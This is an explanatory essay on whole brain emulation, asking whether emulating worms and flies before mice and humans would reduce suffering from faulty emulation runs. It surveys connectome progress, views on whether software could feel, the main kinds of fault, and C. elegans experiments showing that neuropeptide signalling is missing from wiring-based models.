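# Practising brain emulation on worms and flies before mammals: does it reduce suffering?

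## What brain emulation is and why researchers plan to start with small animals

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying the brain of a particular animal or person into software. A microscope would scan the brain in fine detail, a program would turn the scan into a model of the brain's nerve cells and their connections, and a computer would run that model. A good enough copy would behave as the original did, and the same internal processes would produce that behaviour. No one has yet made such a copy of any animal's brain.

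The field's two main planning documents, from 2008 and 2025, both put small animals such as worms and flies before mice and people, for technical reasons. There is also a moral argument for this order: if a brain in software can suffer, early, faulty copies of a mouse or a person might suffer badly, so it would be better to make the mistakes on a worm. Whether this would lower the total amount of suffering depends partly on how emulation works and on what researchers can learn from practising on a small brain.

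### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells and passes signals on. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a typical neuron adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold, then fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels down a long fibre to a synapse, the junction where one neuron acts on the next, and makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Most neurons in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, however, probably never spike and rely on smoothly varying voltages, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

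A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. Researchers can write it as a table in which the entry $A_{ij}$ counts the synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if the connection dampens activity. The table does not give the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal arrives, or the electrical properties of the cells. To simulate the network, researchers have to measure those values, take them from other experiments, or adjust them until the model behaves as expected.

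### Scanning, interpreting and running a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides brain emulation into scanning, interpretation and simulation.

Scanning at the necessary resolution currently destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope. Participants at the workshop generally agreed that emulation would need a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest fibres.

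Interpretation turns the images into a model. Software lines up the sections, traces each neuron through the stack, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates how each part behaves. People then correct the software's errors, which is slow. Reconstructing the newest fly connectome took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work.

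In the last step, a computer updates the state of every modelled neuron, moment by moment, according to local rules. Ideally, the model also controls a simulated body in simulated surroundings, so that its output affects its later sensory input. Each execution of the model is called a run.

Zanichelli and colleagues give equal weight to recording the activity of the animal's neurons, which has to happen before the scan, while the animal is alive. Researchers use these recordings first to set the values that a connectome omits, and then as a benchmark that the finished model has to match.

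Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that builders can emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, if they have an inventory of its parts and connections and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. The larger patterns should then emerge. This makes the project conceivable before neuroscience is complete. But a team that does not know how a brain produces its behaviour has to check a copy by running it and comparing it with the animal. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that designing these tests requires some understanding of the brain's high-level function.

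### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation, though the two words are nearly interchangeable in ordinary usage. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

They also define simulation and emulation more strictly. The original system has a state $x(t)$ that changes according to $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, where $I$ is the input, and it produces outputs $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A model has its own state $X$, update rule $F$ and output rule $G$. The model simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It is an emulation if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

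A brain emulation would probably fail the strict test however good the model was, because brains can behave chaotically. Even with just three connected neurons, two almost identical starting states can soon drift apart, so no copy could track the original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

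Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction between simulation and emulation, and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model is a simulation, even though it may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

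Sandberg and Bostrom say whole brain emulation is feasible only if there is a "suitable level of description", a level of detail below which the brain's finer workings stop making a difference. A programmer can similarly ignore the individual electrons in a chip. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that this level lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside each cell.

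### The technical case for starting small

The roadmap has two phases. In the first, researchers develop the basic methods and find out how much detail they need. The second begins once they have an automated pipeline that produces a working model from tissue. The main task is then to scale up techniques that have already worked on small brains.

The earliest milestone is an emulation of part of a nervous system (a retina, a cluster of invertebrate neurons or a circuit from the visual cortex), built from a scan of one individual instead of from species averages. It would show that emulation based on scan data is feasible. Next comes a complete animal with a fixed set of neurons, such as *C. elegans*. Sandberg and Bostrom list nothing this stage would prove beyond the ability to produce a whole organism, and they allow that researchers might skip it for something more complex. An invertebrate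 that learns, such as a snail or an insect, is a harder test. It would show whether the approach produces appropriate behaviour, and if the experimenters trained the animal before scanning it, they could check whether the copy remembered its training.

Emulating a mouse or rat would then show that the method works on mammalian anatomy. With larger mammals, researchers could study how well individuality, memory and skills survive the process, and investigate safety concerns. The final milestone is an interactive emulation of a human. Each mammalian stage would therefore establish something that success with an insect would not.

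A short chapter on validation comes closest to describing small animals as practice, but it uses "debugging" to criticise how neuroscience tests its results, not to describe a plan for working the faults out of emulations in worms. In software, informal debugging stopped being good enough once programs became large, and the industry turned to systematic testing. Sandberg and Bostrom judge that neuroscience is still in an early "debugging" phase, in which researchers mostly check data by replication, or look for errors when something surprising turns up. A project on the scale of brain emulation would have to build its checks into every step.

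The same chapter does say that early small emulations would help "pave the way" for larger ones, by letting researchers model one small system at several levels of detail and compare the results. Ideally, they would start with the most detailed reference model possible and remove features until the results began to differ. This would show them what a larger emulation can safely leave out. Elsewhere, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that they saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation, and that they expected the attempt to serve as a proof of concept and a test bed.

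Zanichelli and colleagues turn this into a two-part strategy. The first part is what they call "detail-first" work in the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. Researchers would collect the wiring, activity and molecular make-up of the same individual animals, and use the combined data to find out which biological features a faithful emulation needs. This would reduce the risk in more complex species, and validated emulations of small animals would help justify the large investments that mammals require. The second part is to develop the technology for mammals, which includes cheaper connectomes, computers with enough memory and fast enough links between processors, and methods for inferring what a neuron does from its structure.

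That last item is why small animals matter so much to the plan. In a larval zebrafish, microscopes can follow about 80% of the brain's neurons at once, though too slowly to catch individual spikes. In a mouse, the most neurons researchers have recorded at once is about one million out of some 70 million, all near the surface, because brain tissue scatters light. Zanichelli and colleagues see no realistic prospect of recording the rest. A mouse emulation will therefore have to predict the activity of most of its neurons from their shape, wiring and chemistry. Researchers can learn to make that prediction only in an animal where they can measure both these features and the activity.

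Researchers plan to work on the two parts at the same time. They would develop mammalian scanning and hardware while the worm and fly work continued, then apply rules learned from small brains to mammalian wiring maps. Work on the mouse could therefore begin before the fly was finished, and anyone making the moral argument has to account for this.

### Where the four animals stood in late 2026

A fly's brain has nearly 500 times as many neurons as a worm's whole nervous system, a mouse's brain has about 500 times as many as a fly's, and a human brain has over 1,000 times as many as a mouse's.

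| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | the whole nervous system, with about ten datasets from different individuals |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain; 166,700 with the nerve cord | the whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain |

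The worm's connectome has been available since 1986, but no one has yet emulated the worm. Existing models reproduce particular behaviours. BAAIWorm, the most integrated model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, connects 136 modelled neurons to a simulated body that crawls in a realistic zigzag. This is less than half of the worm's neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "whole brain" only for models that include at least 90%.

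Progress on the fly has been faster. The FlyWire consortium published a map of a female brain, with 139,255 neurons, in October 2024. In September 2026 a collaboration that included Google published a map of the male brain and the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that this map has 125 million synaptic connections and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Models built on the female map have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming.

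The release of the male map also prompted many online videos in which virtual flies appeared to play computer games or control robots. Mineault examined how they were made and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The creator of the best-known demonstration, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, acknowledged that the system had learned only one track and made little use of what the fly would see. In other cases, a flexible learning program produced the behaviour and the connectome was irrelevant. Getting an intact connectome to take in sensations and produce behaviour in a continuous loop is still an open research problem.

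Researchers have modelled pieces of mouse cortex and mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Projects are under way to map volumes ten times larger, which would still be only 2–3% of the brain. Human work is less advanced. Supercomputers have run networks of 86 billion simplified neurons, but without a synapse-level map of a human brain, researchers can't wire them correctly, so these runs test computing capacity and fall well short of emulation. The next complete maps will probably come from fish. Januszewski and Jain expect a fully proofread map of a larval zebrafish. Ribeiro, one of the scientists behind the male fly map, called it "a technical roadmap" for mice and humans in a statement quoted in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

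### Ethics in the two documents

Neither planning document gives a moral reason for starting with small animals. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that the 2007 workshop avoided ethics, theories of mind and personal identity because those discussions would go better once people understood the brain more fully. Their scale of success includes a "mind emulation", which would have the same kind of experiences as the original brain, but they don't examine that level. Zanichelli and colleagues say in their preface that they exclude ethics and consciousness. When they write about reducing risk, they mean the risk of an expensive mammalian project going wrong.

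A welfare argument for starting with small animals therefore needs premises that the engineering does not supply. It has to show that an emulation could suffer, and that a fault could make things worse for the emulated animal or person. It also has to show that repairs worked out in worms or flies would spare mice some suffering, without causing too much suffering in the worms and flies. Sandberg discussed the ethics of emulation in later work, separate from the roadmap.

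## The argument that practice lowers suffering, and the failures it is about

The welfare argument for starting with small animals, or practice argument for short, is about reducing the total suffering from faulty runs, in which something is wrong with the model or with the way it executes. It has five premises and needs all of them:

1. Faulty runs of a mammal's brain may involve suffering that sound runs would not.
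2. Small animals reveal many of the same faults. The section on fidelity errors tests this against worm models, and the section on calibration failures and crashes tests it against fly models.
3. The fixes carry over, so that a repair worked out in a fly also helps in a mouse. The section on which fixes carry over tests this.
4. The practice costs less welfare than it saves. The section on what the practice stage costs tests this, including the evidence that worms or flies feel anything.
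5. The saving is not cancelled later. One section tests this against the dominance objection, which is that mammalian and human runs make up almost all the harm, so the order hardly matters. Another asks whether success with flies would bring mammalian runs sooner.

Practice can help only with shared faults, meaning faults in the method that would appear in both a small animal and a mammal. Mammal-only faults cannot appear until someone runs an emulation of a mammal's brain.

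Without premise 1, practice would have nothing to prevent. That premise depends first on whether software can feel at all.

### Whether software could feel anything

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy. People should assume that "any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly, "absent countervailing evidence" (quoted in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*). An emulated mouse would therefore get the same protection as a laboratory mouse, unless there was good reason to think that this particular software lacked a mouse's experience.

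The principle would put few limits on practice runs, because even strict laboratory rules barely cover invertebrates. That limited coverage is not evidence about what a worm feels.

Sandberg offers the principle as a rule for acting while it is uncertain whether software can suffer. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he said that people would probably not agree on that question. He thought useful evidence would start to arrive once people could ask a human emulation whether it was conscious or in pain. By then, the early mouse runs that the practice argument is about would be over.

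Arguments that an emulation might be conscious often start from physics. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes a version by Tyler Bancroft. Brain cells obey physical laws, so mathematics can describe them as precisely as anyone likes, and a computer can solve the equations. If consciousness arises from what those cells do together, a simulation of their activity might be conscious too. The last step is the doubtful one, since a computer can simulate a rainstorm without making anything wet. Bancroft concludes only that we have to consider the possibility.

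Opponents reply that calculation is the wrong kind of process to produce consciousness. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes a hypothetical shortage in which someone has to unplug either a machine that seems conscious or a premature baby's incubator. It argues for unplugging the machine because, on its account, a conscious mind requires a living, embodied system with a metabolism. In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang ties consciousness to energy-dissipating processes in one particular physical system and argues that copying the system's organisation cannot transfer them.

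*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which has the same relevant measurable properties and causal processes. By this standard, even an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's strict sense is still a simulation if it runs on an ordinary computer. It follows the same mathematical update rule as the brain, but the chips that carry out the rule work nothing like neurons. The distinction does not settle whether a simulation could feel, but anyone who thinks that experience depends on the brain's physical processes will conclude that it could not. Chomanski reports a narrower doubt from Eric Mandelbaum. If consciousness arises from the exchange of information between electrical and chemical formats in the brain, developers may have to copy the brain in much finer detail than they expect.

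No experiment can currently decide between these views, but the practice argument does not need one to. Let $p$ be the probability that software copies of brains can feel at all. Let $S$ be the suffering that practice would prevent in mammals if they can, and $C$ the suffering that it would cause in small animals. The expected saving is then $p(S - C)$. Someone who puts $p$ at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% disagree about how much is at stake, but if they agree on $S$ and $C$ they will also agree on which order causes less suffering. (This treats $p$ as the same for a worm and a mouse. A reader who thinks a worm copy less likely to feel can put the difference into $C$.)

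The size of $p$ affects how much money or delay the safer order is worth. The field already plans to begin with small animals, so keeping to that order adds little expense or delay, and a small $p$ is enough to justify it. Holding back all mouse runs until the fly emulation was finished would add more, so it would require a larger $p$.

Birch (2017) makes a similar case about living animals. He argues that when scientists who advise on animal welfare decide whether to say that an animal is in pain, the burden of proof should depend on how morally bad a mistake would be. Under his tentative framework, they should maximise expected welfare. This kind of reasoning needs a minimum probability, or a one-in-a-billion chance that spreadsheets suffer would oblige people to take precautions. It is hard to defend a probability that low for a close copy of a mouse's brain, because serious philosophers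 disagree about whether it could suffer.

### Three ways for a run to fail

A fidelity error occurs when the model omits or misrepresents a feature of the brain that affects how it works. A worm model made entirely of spiking neurons would contain one, since most of the worm's neurons probably never spike.

A calibration failure occurs when the model has the right parts but the wrong values. If a developer set the synapses in a fly's feeding circuit to twice their real strength, the virtual fly might try to eat at the faintest taste of sugar.

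A crash is a run in which activity explodes, dies out or becomes numerically meaningless, or in which the link to the simulated body breaks down. For example, if the model's time steps are too long, each step can add a small error, and the errors can grow until the voltages reach absurd values.

A crash may be the first visible sign of a fault in the model, either a fidelity error or a calibration failure, or of an ordinary programming mistake. A fault in the model is a calibration failure if some choice of parameter values would make the model right, and a fidelity error otherwise. This is hard to judge, because enough tuning can make a model that lacks a part behave correctly, though the model may then fail when conditions change.

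### What a fault could do to experience

Any of these failures could remove experience, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger expects them to make it worse. In a passage that Gizmodo cites, he argues that the first conscious machines would have all kinds of deficits and, because they were conscious, would experience them. Chomanski groups Metzinger with Sander Beckers and John Basl, who also suspect that researchers could create suffering on an enormous scale through engineering errors without knowing it. Metzinger would ban research on artificial consciousness, while Basl proposes milder precautions.

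A deficit does not have to hurt, though. Whether it does depends largely on which part of the brain is emulated wrongly. Mammals release their own opioids and other substances to weaken pain signals, and a model built only from wiring and electrical activity could easily leave these out. In living rats, drugs that block inhibitory signals in the spinal cord can make a light touch provoke the reactions that normally follow a painful one. An emulated mouse with a similar gap might feel pain from ordinary contact with its virtual cage.

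The same omission might make no difference for long periods. Healthy people who take opioid-blocking drugs do not usually start to hurt, so a mouse copy without opioids might feel much like one with them until something painful happened to it. Or the missing chemistry might be part of what makes experience possible, and then nothing would hurt. A talk summarised in Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation* (2025) explores how biological processes beyond the standard electrical activity of neurons may affect the computations behind experience, on timescales from milliseconds to years. If they do, leaving them out would probably change what a copy feels, but the talk's point is too general to show whether the copy would suffer more or less.

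Some omissions would reduce suffering. Sandberg suggested to Live Science that researchers might give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. Leaving them out would be a deliberate fidelity error that could protect the animal in early runs, but developers could not then check whether the model's pain system worked. It would also do nothing about fear or other distress. Ars Technica points out that the proposal assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering.

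In some kinds of chronic pain, the original injury has healed, but nerve cells in the pain pathway have become oversensitive and keep responding. A calibration failure could leave a mouse model in a similar state throughout a run, if every part were in place but the synapses in that pathway were too strong. If the synapses were too weak instead, the model might be numb, or in something like a coma. Many small errors probably change nothing important, because healthy brains also differ in synapse strength.

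Suppose a mouse emulation collapses after 200 milliseconds of simulated time. Neuroscientists disagree about whether that is long enough for a person to become aware of a stimulus. If the model started from a blank resting state, the run may have been too short for an experience to form, but if it started from the state of an animal that was already awake and frightened, it might contain a brief stretch of fear.

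How the activity collapses also matters, because activity that dies out resembles a loss of consciousness, while activity that grows out of control resembles a seizure. Sandberg told Ars Technica that electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest the simulation was "not close at all". He said a counterpart of an epileptic seizure would probably also mean there was no consciousness, but was closer to something worrisome. His caution is reasonable, since people can stay aware during a seizure confined to part of the brain, and some feel intense fear.

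One such collapse could hardly involve much suffering, but developers looking for the cause of a crash restart the model many times, and 10,000 collapses of 200 milliseconds add up to about 33 minutes. It is unclear whether 10,000 separate moments of distress are as bad as half an hour of continuous distress, because a copy restarted from the same state each time would not remember the earlier ones.

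The third hard case is a mouse brain that receives no signals from a body. The developers may have left the body out, which is a fidelity error, or the link to it may have broken, which is a crash. If consciousness requires a living body, as *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* argues, the copy cannot suffer. But dreams suggest that a brain can produce rich experience with very little input from the senses, so the copy might be in something like a dream. It might also be in pain, since many people who lose an arm or a leg feel pain in the missing limb. The software may also fail to represent the signals as missing. If it fills the gap with zeros, the model could receive the same input as a brain whose body had no oxygen or no heartbeat. Because the copy could not squeal or pull away, its developers would have to judge from its neural activity alone whether it was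 suffering.

Premise 1 requires faults to add suffering on balance. Suppose that software can feel and that a fault-free run of a mouse emulation would involve an amount of suffering $s$. A fault removes all experience with probability $r$, and with probability $w$ it adds an amount $d$. On average, the fault then changes the suffering by $wd - rs$. For a mouse resting in a comfortable virtual cage, $s$ is close to zero, so the premise can hold even if faults usually remove experience and only occasionally make it worse. If faults are ten times as likely to remove experience as to worsen it, the premise holds only if $d$ is more than ten times $s$. In a painful experiment $s$ is large, so a fault that removed experience would prevent a lot of suffering. Faults that only dulled pain would lower the total further.

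Nobody can yet quantify $r$, $w$ or $d$, so premise 1 is plausible but unproven. The principle of analogy provides limited help, because a faulty copy should be compared to an injured or sick mouse, and the developers may not know what the injury is. Still, some faults look more likely to cause suffering than others. A model that collapses at once, or whose activity looks nothing like a mouse's, is unlikely to feel anything, but the chance is much higher for one that mostly works but lacks a mechanism to inhibit pain.

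This is a problem for the practice argument, because crude faults are probably the easiest to find in a worm or a fly, and fixing them in a mouse model brings it closer to being able to suffer. For practice to reduce suffering, it must also expose some of the subtler faults.

### Damaged and discarded emulations

How long the harm lasts depends partly on whether developers may switch the emulation off. Laboratories routinely kill a mouse to end its suffering, and the principle of analogy would let them stop an emulated one. They may not be allowed to stop an emulated person. Sandberg told Live Science that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations that we would have a duty to look after. He reasons that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a biological human in a given condition, it is also wrong to do so to an emulation in that condition. Developers could end up with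 many emulated "patients" who need a lot of resources, contribute nothing to improving the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure. It is unclear whether storing such a person while trying to make a better copy would be acceptable. A single fault in a human emulation could therefore cause years of harm, which is a strong reason to find the fault earlier if an animal emulation can reveal it.

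*From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection as one of the ethical issues in developing usable emulations. Model selection is one way to deal with the values that a connectome leaves out. Developers could build many candidate models from the same scan, run each one, compare the results with recordings from the animal and keep the best. Nearly all the rejected candidates would be faulty, so even a project that was going well could produce thousands of faulty runs from a single scanned mouse.

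Discarding a candidate ends any suffering in the run, but it could also be a harm in itself, because it ends an existence, if there was one. Koene says that judgements about whether emulation causes harm or suffering depend on one's philosophy of mind. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it might involve suffering and because it permanently stops experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup would lose only its memories since the backup, which seems less bad, but a rejected candidate may have no backup that anyone intends to run. The practice argument is only about suffering. Someone who also objects to discarding copies has a further reason to want fewer rejected mice, but would have to count the rejected worms and flies too.

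Chomanski is mainly concerned with a problem that would remain even if developers learned to prevent needless suffering. Following Nicholas Vrousalis, he counts one party as vulnerable to another if the first needs something to flourish, only the second can provide it, and the second is free to withhold it. Emulations fit this description unusually well, since anyone with access to the computer could change or erase them. An emulation in a faulty run needs a repair or an end to the run, and only the people who control the computer can provide either.

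To judge whether creating such beings is permissible, Chomanski imagines a man to whom a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects. The child would have an implanted device that lets the man alter its mood and personality, or kill it. Accepting would be permissible in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but not in a world of cruel people. The real world lies in between, so the answer depends on whether institutions make it in people's interest not to abuse their power.

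Chomanski proposes that humanlike emulations pay competing protection agencies out of their earnings. An emulated mouse has no earnings, cannot sign a contract and cannot easily communicate what it wants. Animal law may not help much either, since the main US statute, the Animal Welfare Act, excludes rats and mice bred for research. Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep some of the damages, but concedes that they would then profit from abuse. The threat of a lawsuit might deter cruelty and neglect, but it would do much less about unnoticed faults, which practice on smaller animals is meant to catch.

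### Suffering in accurate runs

Fixing faults does not reduce suffering that an emulation reproduces correctly. In *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) suggests that an experiment too painful to do on a living animal may also be too painful to do on its emulation. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, accurate emulations should let researchers run at least some experiments digitally before trying them in living subjects, for instance in mental health research. Studies of depression or anxiety often put animals into a state of distress, and an emulated mouse would be useful for them only if it reproduced that state. If software can feel, a more accurate model is therefore more likely to suffer.

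A single run can contain both kinds of harm. Suppose a researcher tests a new painkiller by applying heat to an emulated mouse's paw, and the model lacks some of the chemistry that dampens pain. The pain a living mouse would have felt comes from the experiment, and any pain beyond that comes from the fault. Practice on flies might remove the excess, if flies can reveal the fault. The researcher would have to change the experiment or not run it to remove the rest. Routine runs, in which people use an emulation after accepting its method as working, would still carry the harm that comes from the experiment, however well the developers had practised. Premise 5 depends largely on how many routine runs there would be.

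## Fidelity errors: what worm models have shown to be missing

If practice on small animals exposes what emulations are missing, it should have done so first in *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years, can breed worms by the thousand, and can switch on one neuron in a living worm and watch how the others respond.

### Why the 1986 diagram did not produce a working worm

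Zanichelli and colleagues report that the makers of the original diagram pieced it together from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. The makers counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The diagram also had a major gap in the ventral cord, a bundle of nerves that runs along the body. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, earlier attempts to complete the diagram had assumed, without good reason, that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the rest.

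Even a perfect diagram would leave most of a model blank. In a simple model without gap junctions, the voltage $V_i$ of neuron $i$ changes according to

$$C_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -G_i (V_i - E_i) + \sum_j N_{ij}\, w_{ij}\, s(V_j) + P_i$$

The diagram supplies only the synapse counts, $N_{ij}$. The effect of one synapse, $w_{ij}$, is positive if the synapse excites the receiving cell and negative if it inhibits the cell. $C_i$, $G_i$ and $E_i$ are the cell's electrical properties, which determine how fast its voltage changes and where it settles. The function $s$ converts the sending cell's voltage into transmitter release. $P_i$ stands for chemical signals that reach the cell without crossing a synapse.

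Wrong values for $w_{ij}$ or $G_i$ are calibration failures, while leaving out $P_i$ is a fidelity error unless other values can make up for it. $P_i$ could be large. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the worm has over 300 neuropeptides, which are short protein-like molecules that neurons release as signals, and about 150 receptors for them. Biologists have identified 461 pairs in which a peptide activates a receptor.

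The best-known attempt to supply the missing information is OpenWorm, an international open-science project that began around 2011. It aims to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology by simulating its neurons and soft body (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014, *OpenWorm*). The developers had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that carry current across a cell's membrane, so they borrowed values from other species. They also did not know how much detail the model needed. *c302* (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018) therefore presents software that generates models of the worm's nervous system at several levels of detail. The simulated worm could move in a basic way, but its neurons received no signals back from its body.

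In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) admire OpenWorm but blame its limits on a lack of data. Nobody had run experiments designed to measure the values a simulation needs. Modellers also could not infer those values from the worm's behaviour, because many different sets of neuronal properties produce the same behaviour.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

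In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran the kind of experiment OpenWorm had lacked. They needed a worm in which light could activate any neuron and a fluorescent protein could show which neurons responded. *TWISP*, which describes the strain they used, explains that the usual combinations of proteins work poorly for this, partly because the light used to read activity can also trigger the neurons.

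The team held each worm still, but awake, under a microscope. Every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes, they stimulated one neuron with a laser for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and recorded the others. Coloured markers showed which neuron was which, so the team could pool the results from 113 worms. The recordings covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs of a stimulated and an observed neuron, or 66% of all possible pairs. The team observed each of these pairs between 1 and 59 times.

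In 1,310 pairs, about 6%, the response was consistent enough to pass a strict statistical test. Randi and colleagues call these pairs functionally connected, meaning that a signal gets from one neuron to the other, possibly through others. A synapse count describes only the direct route, so they could not compare the counts directly with the responses. Instead, they built a model from the connectome, took the signs of the synapses from gene expression, made standard assumptions about timing and stimulated the model's neurons.

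The predictions were poor. A perfect prediction scores 1 on $R^2$, the usual measure of fit, but the model scored below 0, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. The wiring was still somewhat informative. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to be functionally connected, and pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to have larger ones. According to The Transmitter's *C. elegans* page, two later preprints had similarly mixed results, finding that the worm's synaptic map looks little like its functional map but can still help to predict neuronal activity.

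A model can score badly because its values are wrong or because it lacks a part. To find out which, Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs of the synapses to the measurements, but allowed no connection absent from the wiring diagram. In the equation above, this means adjusting $w_{ij}$ freely while keeping $P_i$ at zero. The fit improved but was still poor, so wrong strengths and signs were probably not the whole problem. The test isn't conclusive, because it relied on simplifying assumptions, and errors in the model's timing could account for some of the remaining mismatch.

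To find what was missing, the team then repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* that disrupts the release of neuropeptides and some other chemical messengers outside synapses. If these messengers were part of the problem, a model based on wiring alone should describe the mutants better than normal worms. It did, but it fit even the mutants poorly, so other faults must remain.

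The clearest example is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections. The model predicted that stimulating RID would have no effect on three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. None has a direct connection from RID, but all three have receptors for peptides that RID releases.

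Across the whole dataset, Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs with a functional connection in normal worms and good evidence of no connection in the mutants. This is probably an underestimate, since the search would miss any pair that communicates through both synapses and peptides. These signals travelled about as fast as other signals, so a modeller can't treat neuropeptides only as a slow background influence.

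The experiment had limits. The engineered worms were sluggish, averaging 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Stimulating one neuron at a time cannot reveal effects that need two inputs at once. Some connections may also work only in certain internal states, which a worm held under a microscope may never enter. The last limit matters for welfare because a search for missing parts has to include the conditions in which those parts would act. A test for missing natural opioids in an emulated mouse, for example, would have to include pain.

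### Finding an omission and confirming the repair

The experiments on RID follow most of a general procedure for finding and correcting omissions in a model. Researchers use the model to predict the effect of a perturbation, such as stimulating a neuron or deleting a gene, then perform the same perturbation on the living animal and compare the results. If the results differ and adjusting the model's existing values can't remove the difference, they add a candidate for the missing part and test the model again.

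For RID, the repair would be a $P_i$ term that links it to cells with the right receptors. The repaired model would have to predict results that weren't used to design the repair, because extra adjustable links nearly always improve the fit to old data. It should respond like a normal worm with the peptide links switched on, and like an *unc-31* mutant with them off. Researchers could also test a version with the same number of random links instead. If that version's predictions improved just as much, the improvement would come from the added flexibility and would not be evidence for the peptides.

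Other modellers now use Randi and colleagues' data for the comparison step. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, covers a core group of neurons involved in forward and backward movement. Its developers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and produced a map that could be compared with the measured one. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) uses the atlas as a fixed test set for a connectome-based model, with 168 stimulated and 185 responding neurons.

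Randi and colleagues accounted for the effects of neuropeptides without modelling them. From their measurements they calculated how activity in one neuron changes activity in another, and built a simulation from these rules. The simulation predicted which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm better than the synapse counts or the connectome model did. But this method only works in an animal whose neurons researchers can stimulate and record on this scale, which rules out the mouse.

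### A model that crawls with parts missing

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, shows how well a model can perform despite known omissions. It builds on OpenWorm's cell shapes and body and adds feedback from the environment. The simulated surroundings affect the neurons, the neurons drive the muscles, and the movement changes what the neurons receive next.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the developers divided each modelled neuron into compartments less than two micrometres long and gave the network 14 types of ion channel. They checked the electrical behaviour of five representative neurons against recordings from real cells, and assigned values to the others based on their function. An optimisation program then set the synapses' properties so that the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. The program did not have to keep each synapse consistent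 with the transmitter that the real synapse uses.

The model fitted real worms closely by the developers' measure. They calculated the correlation between each pair of neurons' activity in the model and in real worms, and the mean squared difference between the two sets of correlations was 0.076. The simulated worm has 96 muscles and crawls in a zigzag towards an attractive chemical. When the developers removed the synapses, the gap junctions or the neurons' branches, the network's activity became abnormal and the worm had trouble moving forwards.

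The model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and all behaviour beyond this kind of navigation. It also leaves out neuropeptides. As of September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues had found no simulation of the worm that included them.

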